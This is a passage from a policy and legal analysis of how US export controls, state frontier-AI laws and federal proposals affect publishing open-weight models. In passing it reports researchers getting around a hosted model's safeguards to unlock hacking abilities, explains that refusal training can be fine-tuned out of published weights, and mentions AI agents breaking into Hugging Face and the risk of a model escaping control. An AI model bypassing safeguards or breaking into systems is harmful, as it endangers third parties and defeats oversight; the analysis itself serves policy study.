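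A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception if they met certain security conditions, but BIS would normally refuse applications for recipients based elsewhere. The control also applied to weights produced abroad in data centres that used chips subject to US export controls. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria, but it expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

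The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. Its security conditions for data centres also stated that they did not prevent anyone from intentionally publishing weights, data or code.

Open models affected which closed models needed a licence. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt, although it was above the 10^26 threshold. Stronger open releases could therefore exempt more closed models, and a halt to open releases would have kept the effective threshold from rising.

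BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described this as an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open ones, but the rule itself measured power in operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took only about 10^25 operations to train, by the estimate given earlier. If the best open model came from a run that efficient, matching it would take far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the exemption would not have raised the threshold. A developer that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model weaker than the best open one would still have needed a licence.

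Closed models built on open ones were also exempt if the extra training stayed within a limit. ArentFox Schiff puts the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training compute of the most advanced open model, whichever is higher. WilmerHale gives 10^25 operations or 10%. Under either version, a company could have taken an open model, trained it further with as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's entire training run, and kept the result closed without needing a licence.

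### Why BIS exempted open weights, and how the rule ended

In the preamble to its rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and support powerful cyberattacks. These dangers do not depend on whether a model is open or closed.

The exemption had a legal basis, since the regulations already excluded published technology. BIS also judged, as a matter of policy, that the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. Commerce's telecommunications agency, NTIA, had previously recommended that the government monitor open models and compare the evidence with set thresholds to decide when a policy change was justified. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones because nobody would have reason to steal their weights when better ones were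 free to download.

The exemption made little difference at first. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under half the threshold. BIS left itself room to reconsider if open models became more dangerous by including the word "currently".

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May, so no developer had to obtain a licence under 4E091. BIS promised a replacement rule without giving a date, according to WilmerHale, but Commerce used a letter when it next tried to control a model.

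### The June 2026 letters

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its foreign employees in the United States.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the letter to a warning from another American company. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies the company as Amazon and adds that the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.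 Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

The restriction targeted foreigners, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

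The administration lifted the remaining controls around 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Their availability may have contributed to the reversal, but the new safeguards could also explain it.

Kessler defended the process at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other departments do not necessarily review an is-informed letter the way they review a licence application. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

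When a member asked what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The White House's review covers only closed models, so the developer of an open model has no equivalent review before release and no official clearance to cite if BIS objects.

### Why a hosted model is a different legal question

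The letter was legally doubtful, largely because Anthropic's customers received only answers from a server, not the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS stated in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

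Commerce could reply that access to a model amounts to release because a customer can extract much of the model's ability through distillation. Commerce's treatment of ordinary software weakens that argument. Engineers can reconstruct source code, which people write, from object code, which machines run, though the process is slow and imperfect, much like distillation. The regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports, so access to an item does not normally count as a release just because someone could extract something from it.

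Commerce also relied on two provisions that were an awkward fit:

- **Section 744.22 of the regulations** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick's letter covered foreign persons of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.
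- **Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's Title 50**, part of the 2018 Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The same section provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify such technology. Kessler testified that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

A third difficulty was that the letter treated the models themselves as the controlled technology. The 2018 Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name one. Commerce could try to control individual answers instead. If a model told a foreign user how to build a controlled weapon component, the answer could itself be controlled technology. This theory would justify controls on particular answers more easily than a ban on access to the whole model. Just Security's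 *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* treats outputs as a neglected issue separate from the weights.

Sanctions would not have been an easier route. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia, but its powers come from a different statute, and the Berman amendment limits them by protecting informational materials. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court on 23 June, citing that protection among its arguments. Commerce lifted the controls about a week later, which may leave the court with nothing to decide.

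Anyone abroad who downloads published weights receives the complete working model, so Commerce would have little difficulty showing that technology had crossed the border. The dispute would instead be about whether the regulations still covered the weights once they were published. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic too could have used the exclusion for published technology, but this seems a stretch, because the company had made a service widely available while keeping the weights secret.

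### An American lab about to publish

Suppose an American lab has trained a model and plans to upload the weights to Hugging Face, where anyone will be able to download, modify and share them. The result of each export-control check depends on whether the lab has uploaded the weights yet.

| Check | Before the upload | After the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Covered, because the weights are unpublished American technology | Excluded as published technology |
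| Control list | BIS does not enforce 4E091, and it exempted open models anyway | Does not apply |
| Recipient and use | A private transfer to a Chinese military-intelligence agency would need a licence | The file needs no licence, but knowingly helping such an agency could still be illegal |
| Deemed export | Giving the weights to foreign staff needs a licence only if another check requires one | Does not apply |
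| Is-informed letter | BIS could tell the lab that it needs a licence | Too late to stop the release |

The lab's choice of licence could affect the first check. Section 734.7 requires that the public be free to pass the material on, which a permissive open-source licence clearly allows. A licence like Kimi K3's is less certain to qualify, because it requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement. But it does not stop ordinary users from sharing the file, and in 2025 BIS described the exempt models simply as those with "widely available" weights. If a licence prohibited redistribution, it would be much harder to argue that the weights had been published.

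If a lab took the precaution of checking every user's identity and refusing downloads from certain countries, its weights might no longer count as published, and the export rules would continue to apply. Just Security argues that identity checks would also destroy the core of open access.

The rule on helping military-intelligence agencies can apply to Americans even when the regulations do not cover the item involved. Whether it applies depends on what the person knows about the recipient. Posting a file for everyone would rarely trigger the rule, but helping a particular Chinese military laboratory install the file could.

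If the lab received no letter, it could publish on Friday without an export licence. The measure would then not stop the release, so the answer to the first of the four checks would be no.

### Could a letter stop the upload?

Suppose instead that the lab receives a letter on Thursday requiring a licence to export the weights, including by posting them online. Commerce could argue that the published exclusion covers only technology that is already public. On that reading, the regulations still apply to the weights on Thursday because they are private, and uploading them would be an export of a controlled item.

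The lab would reply that uploading the weights is itself publication. The regulations support this reading. They do not require permission to publish, and they treat a manuscript as published when a researcher submits it to a journal with the intention of making it public. For years, Commerce also told researchers in its guidance that the rules did not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". Commerce wrote a specific provision to treat posting encryption software on the internet as an export, but it has no such provision for weights.

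The lab therefore has the better argument under the present regulations. If the letter relied on the power to impose interim controls, the lab could add that the statute does not allow Commerce to use it on material the Berman amendment protects. That argument would also depend on the unsettled question of whether weights are informational material.

In practice, though, the letter would probably stop the upload, at least for some weeks. Wilful violations of export controls carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and few executives would take that risk to test an argument about the meaning of "published". Anthropic objected strongly to the letter it received but still complied immediately. Suing would also be difficult, because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. The lab would have to argue that the department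 had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

A letter has to arrive before the release, so BIS would need to know about it in advance. The lab has no general duty under the export rules to announce a release. A letter to one lab would also leave others free to publish comparable models.

Commerce could prepare a more durable control by writing an exception to section 734.7, the exclusion for published material, for weights above some level of capability and adding those weights to the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might use 0Y521, a temporary category for newly identified technology, to publish a common threshold for developers. A 0Y521 listing would affect closed models immediately, but it would stop open releases only if Commerce also changed the exclusion. A court would then probably have to consider the First Amendment.

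### Are weights speech?

The government has tried before to use export controls to stop publication. In the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to publish encryption programs online. Two academics challenged the rules.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 in his favour. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another. They held that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking) because it gave officials too much discretion and didn't provide firm deadlines or court review for their decisions. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its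 rules, and the courts never issued a final ruling on them.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In his case, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, which may give the government more room to regulate it. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional.

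These cases help a lab less than supporters of open models sometimes suggest. *Bernstein* is no longer binding precedent, and *Junger* binds only the federal courts in four states. Both concerned source code, which a person writes and another person can read. The *Bernstein* panel declined to hold that all software is expressive.

Model weights resemble object code or a machine part more than an essay, because people don't write them number by number and can't read them to learn what the developer thinks. On the other hand, researchers study weights to find out how a model works, compare them with other models and publish the results. A developer that releases weights is sharing experimental results with other scientists. The Supreme Court has also held, in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), that creating and distributing information can be speech even when it is commercial data.

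If courts decided that weights were speech, the government could still regulate them. Courts would apply a less demanding test to a rule aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, than to one aimed at the ideas it expresses. But a licence requirement restrains publication in advance, and courts are especially suspicious of such restraints, though they have occasionally allowed one for national security. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A court order against one lab could become pointless in the same way if a rival released a similar model.

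Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible advice for legislators, because the first lawsuit could end a system without them.

The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and to prove that the film was unprotected. It also required a quick court decision. Later cases also require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse permission simply because they dislike the applicant.

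For model weights, Congress could require BIS to publish a list of the dangerous capabilities that trigger a review and the tests that measure them. BIS might have 30 days to approve a release or ask a judge to block it, and the lab could publish if BIS missed the deadline. The letter to Anthropic had none of these features, and Lutnick kept the power to change its terms. A similar letter to a lab about to publish would be much more vulnerable in court, as long as the judge accepted that weights are speech.

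### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks at the right chokepoints, which are places where a few companies control something that many others need. The six steps from training to sale show where to look for them.

Training is the most promising stage to control. A frontier run needs thousands of advanced chips, bought or rented from a small number of suppliers, and export controls already cover many of these chips. Developers who release weights also withhold a great deal, such as training code, data-preparation methods and unreleased versions of a model. This unpublished material can remain under the regulations, and it may help a foreign developer more than another finished model would.

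Regulators have a brief opportunity to control weights at publication, subject to the legal problems already described, and almost none when people download them. Hosting of large models is easier to control, but the June dispute shows that BIS's existing power over remote use is uncertain.

Controls on chips and unpublished training methods could slow the next generation of open models without making publication illegal. They would also make a fallback harder to build, since training from scratch requires both.

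## Checking state frontier-model laws and the proposed federal power to block a release

Frontier-model laws apply to a developer wherever its users are, whereas export controls apply to a release because it crosses a border. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws, and none of them forbids publishing a model's weights. Several federal proposals would let the government block a release. If one became law, an open-weight model could fail a safety test that the same model would pass if it ran only on its developer's servers.

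### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

Open-model developers have worried about these laws since SB 1047, a bill by California State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

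An early draft defined a full shutdown broadly enough to include other people's copies and derivative models. No open-weight developer could have promised that, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's disk. Wiener later narrowed the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. After that change, the shutdown duty alone would not have stopped anyone from publishing weights.

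The bill's release ban was harder to comply with. A developer could not make a covered model public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included a biological attack with mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

The original developer would also have been responsible for most modified copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, about three times the training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and spending more than $10 million. A hobbyist who removed a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars would have been far below these thresholds, so the original developer would have had to consider what strangers might do with cheap fine-tuning before uploading the weights.

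Critics who said the bill would end open releases exaggerated its immediate effect. It required reasonable care, not certainty, and the largest open-weight model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was well below the compute threshold. Their concern about later models was more justified, because the developer of an open model that could help substantially with a cyberattack would have struggled to show that publishing it was a reasonable risk.

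Newsom gave a different reason for the veto. He objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. An expert report he commissioned then emphasised transparency and reporting, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of SB 53.

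### What the three states require

New York's law, the RAISE Act, appears twice in the table because the legislature rewrote it before it took effect in its present form.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | Replaced in March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
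| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some distilled models that cost over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heavier duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
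| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on risky releases | No | Yes | No | No |

The other two statutes are based on California's, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. By the time it releases a frontier model, any developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level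 help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each new model. They must send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

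New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a registration requirement. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule, and the version of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the first chamber set a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file.

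Of the requirements in current laws, registration comes closest to a condition on release. A company must file a statement giving its names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but its model does not have to pass a test to register. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026) in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's new office can also make rules, so it could require more paperwork. A rule that let the office reject a dangerous model would go well beyond the disclosure system the legislature wrote.

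Of the three states, only Illinois requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit and framework duties start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the law's other safety requirements, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could criticise a release but not stop it. Akerman compares the approach to securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves buyers to judge them.

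### The release ban New York dropped

The first version of RAISE that the New York legislature passed would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. This ban was similar to the one in SB 1047 and would have raised the same difficulty about modified copies.

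The first version of the RAISE Act also covered some models distilled from frontier models. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* puts the cost threshold for these models at $5 million. A large laboratory that distilled its flagship model into a cheaper open-weight one might therefore have had to meet the same standard for both models.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers change it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, which repealed the earlier text and left out the release ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely the replacement follows the California law. Claims that RAISE could block an open release are probably based on the old version.

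The change from computing costs to revenue also matters to open-model developers. Under the first version, a start-up that had spent $150 million on training frontier models would have had all the duties before earning any revenue. Under the amended law, it has only the lighter ones until its annual revenue passes $500 million.

### Clauses that affect published weights

Publishing weights counts as deployment under all three laws, because they define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying or modification. The transparency report is therefore due when the developer uploads the weights. Illinois exempts access given mainly for research or evaluation, so sharing weights privately with a university might not count as deployment there, though a public upload to Hugging Face almost certainly would.

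The duty to follow a published framework can restrict open releases indirectly, by enforcing whatever limits a company has set for itself. Suppose a company's framework promises that it will not publish the weights of any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons. If the company publishes the weights of such a model anyway, it breaks the law. It can change the framework, but it must publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

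A first fine would be at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of a company just over the $500 million threshold. Damage to the company's reputation would probably matter more.

None of the laws treats releasing weights openly as a security failure. Companies must explain in their frameworks how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, which leaves them free to release other weights. If an open licence permits users to modify a model, their changes probably won't count as the "unauthorized" modification that triggers an incident report. But if a modified copy contributed to a catastrophe, the original developer would still have to report it once it found out.

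The laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly available, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI model. So a developer could not leave a danger out of its assessment on the grounds that another model, such as Kimi, already gives the same answers.

The state laws pose little risk to people who adapt open models. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 threshold. The most natural reading is that a company fine-tuning someone else's model counts only its own operations. The Illinois wording is less explicit, but it would be strange if a small amount of fine-tuning made a hobbyist a frontier developer. SB 1047 kept the original developer responsible for small modifications, whereas the current laws mostly don't cover them.

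### Federal proposals to block releases

The most serious attempt at a federal blocking power came from Senate negotiations in September 2026 between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the draft would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it considered unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

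The negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The developer of a hosted model could cite its monitoring of users and its ability to withdraw the service. An open-weight developer would have to rely on steps it took before releasing the weights, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

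Nobody had settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. As of 14 September, the negotiators had not published a text (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold thought it unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, unveiled a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

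The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, including the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. An earlier House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An override could reduce the number of reports an open-weight developer has to file, but if it came with a federal power to block releases, the developer would also risk a ban.

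Safety groups opposed that part of the deal. In a letter to senators on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies called for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, with states free to add more requirements (ARI, 2026). The letter's minimum demands do not mention open weights, though a government-set standard could still cover them.

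In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, supporters unveiled a House "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). A shutdown order would work on a hosted model. For an open-weight model, it could bind the developer and large hosting companies, but not people who already had copies. The government would therefore get most of its control over open models by using its power to restrict them before publication.

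Congress had enacted neither the Senate proposal nor the kill-switch bill by early December. Both would have to start again in the next Congress. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts, which may improve both measures' prospects there.

### Anthropic's plans and the voluntary review

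Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made his own proposal in June, writing that the government should have releases "blocked or reversed" if they failed high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his essay, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 were no longer enough.

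Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the states' threshold. Quartz (2026) reports that it would apply only to companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run used roughly 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the framework's compute threshold, and its later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could push the total over. A similar law could therefore apply to open-weight models that the state laws don't cover.

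The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government could stop a deployment under Anthropic's plan, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, could not. Under OpenAI's plan, an open-weight developer could still publish its model after a bad evaluation, though the evaluation might deter customers and investors.

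In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation on risk assessment, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and the overall pace of development. The government could block risky training, stopping a model before there were any weights to publish. Amodei wanted federal law to mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. The outline is still a proposal, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

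The federal government currently has only a voluntary review, which followed an executive order of 2 June 2026. Developers of powerful closed models can choose to submit them to government experts before release, but the review gives officials no power to forbid a release. Developers still have a reason to cooperate, because the Commerce Department used an export letter against Anthropic later in June.

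Some open-weight developers, who have no such review, might prefer a mandatory test. Passing it would give a company something to show nervous customers and would make a later order against the same model harder to justify.

### Why a hosted model can pass a test that its weights would fail

A company that hosts a model adds safeguards outside the model. One program can block a dangerous request before it reaches the model, and another can check the answer before it reaches the user. Staff can look for suspicious patterns across many conversations and close accounts. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests adds a safeguard inside the weights.

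Someone who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not the other safeguards, and can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals. In a July statement on open weights, Anthropic said the main safety difference between open and closed models is that guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to published weights, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

The difference could easily decide whether a model passes a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model passes if it gives useful help with at most 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests. Without any safeguards, the model helps with 400. Refusal training reduces that to 40, and filters on the company's servers stop 38 of those, so the hosted model passes with 2. The published model has identical weights but fails, because a tester who downloads it gets 40 harmful answers at first and close to 400 after removing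 the refusals.

The gap widens over time. Anthropic could add safeguards to Fable 5 in June because it controlled the servers, but a developer that finds a weakness in published weights can only release a better version and hope that people switch. Testers of an open model therefore have to consider attacks that people may invent after its release.

The best technical answer is to keep dangerous abilities out of the weights. Moonshot took this approach when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Anthropic also mentions its research with the company AE Studio on modular training. If developers could confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, they could leave that part out of the public version. A user might still teach the model the missing knowledge, but this would take suitable data and more work than removing a refusal. The drawback is that some of this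 knowledge is also useful to security researchers and biologists.

Supporters of open models also argue that a test should measure how much danger a release adds. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is already on thousands of disks, blocking a slightly weaker American model protects very little. This is a strong argument against blocking a model that is weaker than the best open one. It is less convincing for a model that would become the best, and it becomes circular if every developer uses the previous release to justify the next.

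Microsoft's open letter adds that open models help defenders. Amodei doubts that this holds in every field. A capable model might help someone produce a pandemic virus quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in a well-funded emergency. Defenders are in a better position in cybersecurity because they can use the same model to find flaws and can often fix them within days. A single pass mark for both fields would make little sense.

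### One test for every capable model

Amodei would prefer to require the same safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and from any country. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He denies that this amounts to a ban, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that he has "never advocated" one. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models carry extra risk.

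Forkast objects that such a system creates expensive compliance work and favours established companies. The exemption for less capable models partly addresses this, since most open releases would not be tested, but it doesn't help a small company that trains a very capable model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells hosted models and its filters would help them pass the tests.

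"The same test" can also mean two different things. Testers could examine open and closed models as customers receive them, in which case only the closed models get credit for their filters. Or they could examine the weights alone, without filters, in which case a closed model might fail because of answers that no customer could obtain. The first approach better measures danger to the public, though closed models would also need a check on how well the company protects their weights from theft.

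The effect on open releases would depend on the pass mark. If every frontier model without filters failed, the law would end open releases at the frontier without mentioning open weights. If the mark were based on the danger a model adds to what open models already pose, models less capable than the best existing open model would mostly pass. Developers of open models cannot yet know whether they could publish under a proposal that leaves the pass mark to a regulator, as the Senate draft might have done. A power to block releases would also face the First Amendment objections to requiring a license before publication.

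### The safe-harbour proposal

The Manhattan Institute starts instead from the problem that American companies rarely publish their strongest models, even though the law allows it. The leading laboratories withhold even their older models, partly because they fear that competitors will distil them. They also want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and other security threats.

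The institute's proposal, published in October 2026, combines the two. A laboratory that claimed the antitrust protection, or safe harbour, would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

The safe harbour would require a developer to publish its model once the model passes a safety test, even if the developer would prefer not to, whereas a blocking power would make passing a condition of publishing. The schedule would also let businesses plan around the next release.

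However, the evaluation could undermine the bargain. If it tested bare weights strictly, the strongest models would fail and the public would receive smaller or older ones. A laboratory would also have little reason to make its open version pass if failure excused it from publishing. Congress could instead require a weaker substitute whenever a model failed, which would give the public regular releases, though not necessarily of the best models.

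Laboratories could also decline the safe harbour. The proposal might increase the supply of American open models, but it would not protect a developer outside the arrangement from a separate federal ban.

### The same model from a start-up and a large company

Suppose two American developers each train the same mixture-of-experts model, with 200 billion active parameters and 100 trillion training tokens. The training compute is:

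6 × (200 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The model is therefore above the states' threshold. One developer is an independent start-up that had $40 million in revenue in 2026, and the other is a company that had $2 billion. Both publish the weights on 1 February 2027.

| Duty | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Basic facts about the model | The same, plus summaries of its risk assessments |
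| Safety framework | None | Required in California and New York, and in Illinois from 2028 |
| Registration | None | New York and Illinois |
| Incident reports | All three states | All three states |
| Annual audit | None | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Fines for breaking the reporting and framework rules | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois |
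| Permission to publish | Not needed | Not needed, but it must follow its own framework |

The start-up has duties but faces little penalty for breaching them, because the main fines apply only to large developers. If a large company controlled the start-up, their revenues would count together and the start-up would have the heavier duties too. An ordinary minority investment would not do this. If both developers had used half as many tokens, the total would have been 6 × 10^25 operations and none of the three laws would have covered either release. This gap matters because some frontier models now need less than 10^26 operations.

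Both developers can publish under any of the state laws, so the answer to the first of the four checks is no. Under Anthropic's June framework, if the large company's revenue came mainly from AI, it would need to pass a test, and the government could block its release. The start-up would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on AI research. If exempt, it could publish the same weights that the large company had to keep private, so the public could still get the model.

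A federal law based on capability would remove that difference. If the bare weights failed the law's test, neither developer could lawfully publish them in the United States, and anyone who wanted an open model that strong would have to look for one abroad.

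## Listing the sources of open models that would remain

Most of the strong open models available from abroad today are Chinese, and the companies that publish them could stop at any time. Supporters of decentralised training see this as the weakness of all open-weight releases, and conclude that users can depend only on models they have trained themselves. That conclusion follows only if no other source of open models would remain.

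### The argument from dependence

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, makes the case in the most detail. Volunteers can sustain an ordinary open-source program by donating their time, but training a base model costs millions of dollars. Long (2024) argues in *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* that open AI therefore needs "at least one megacorp (or state)" to keep giving models away. He expects the free releases to end. Free weights help a company attract developers early on, but training costs keep rising and the company eventually needs a return. Companies also increasingly train on private data, which makes publishing the weights legally risky and gives them a good excuse to stop.

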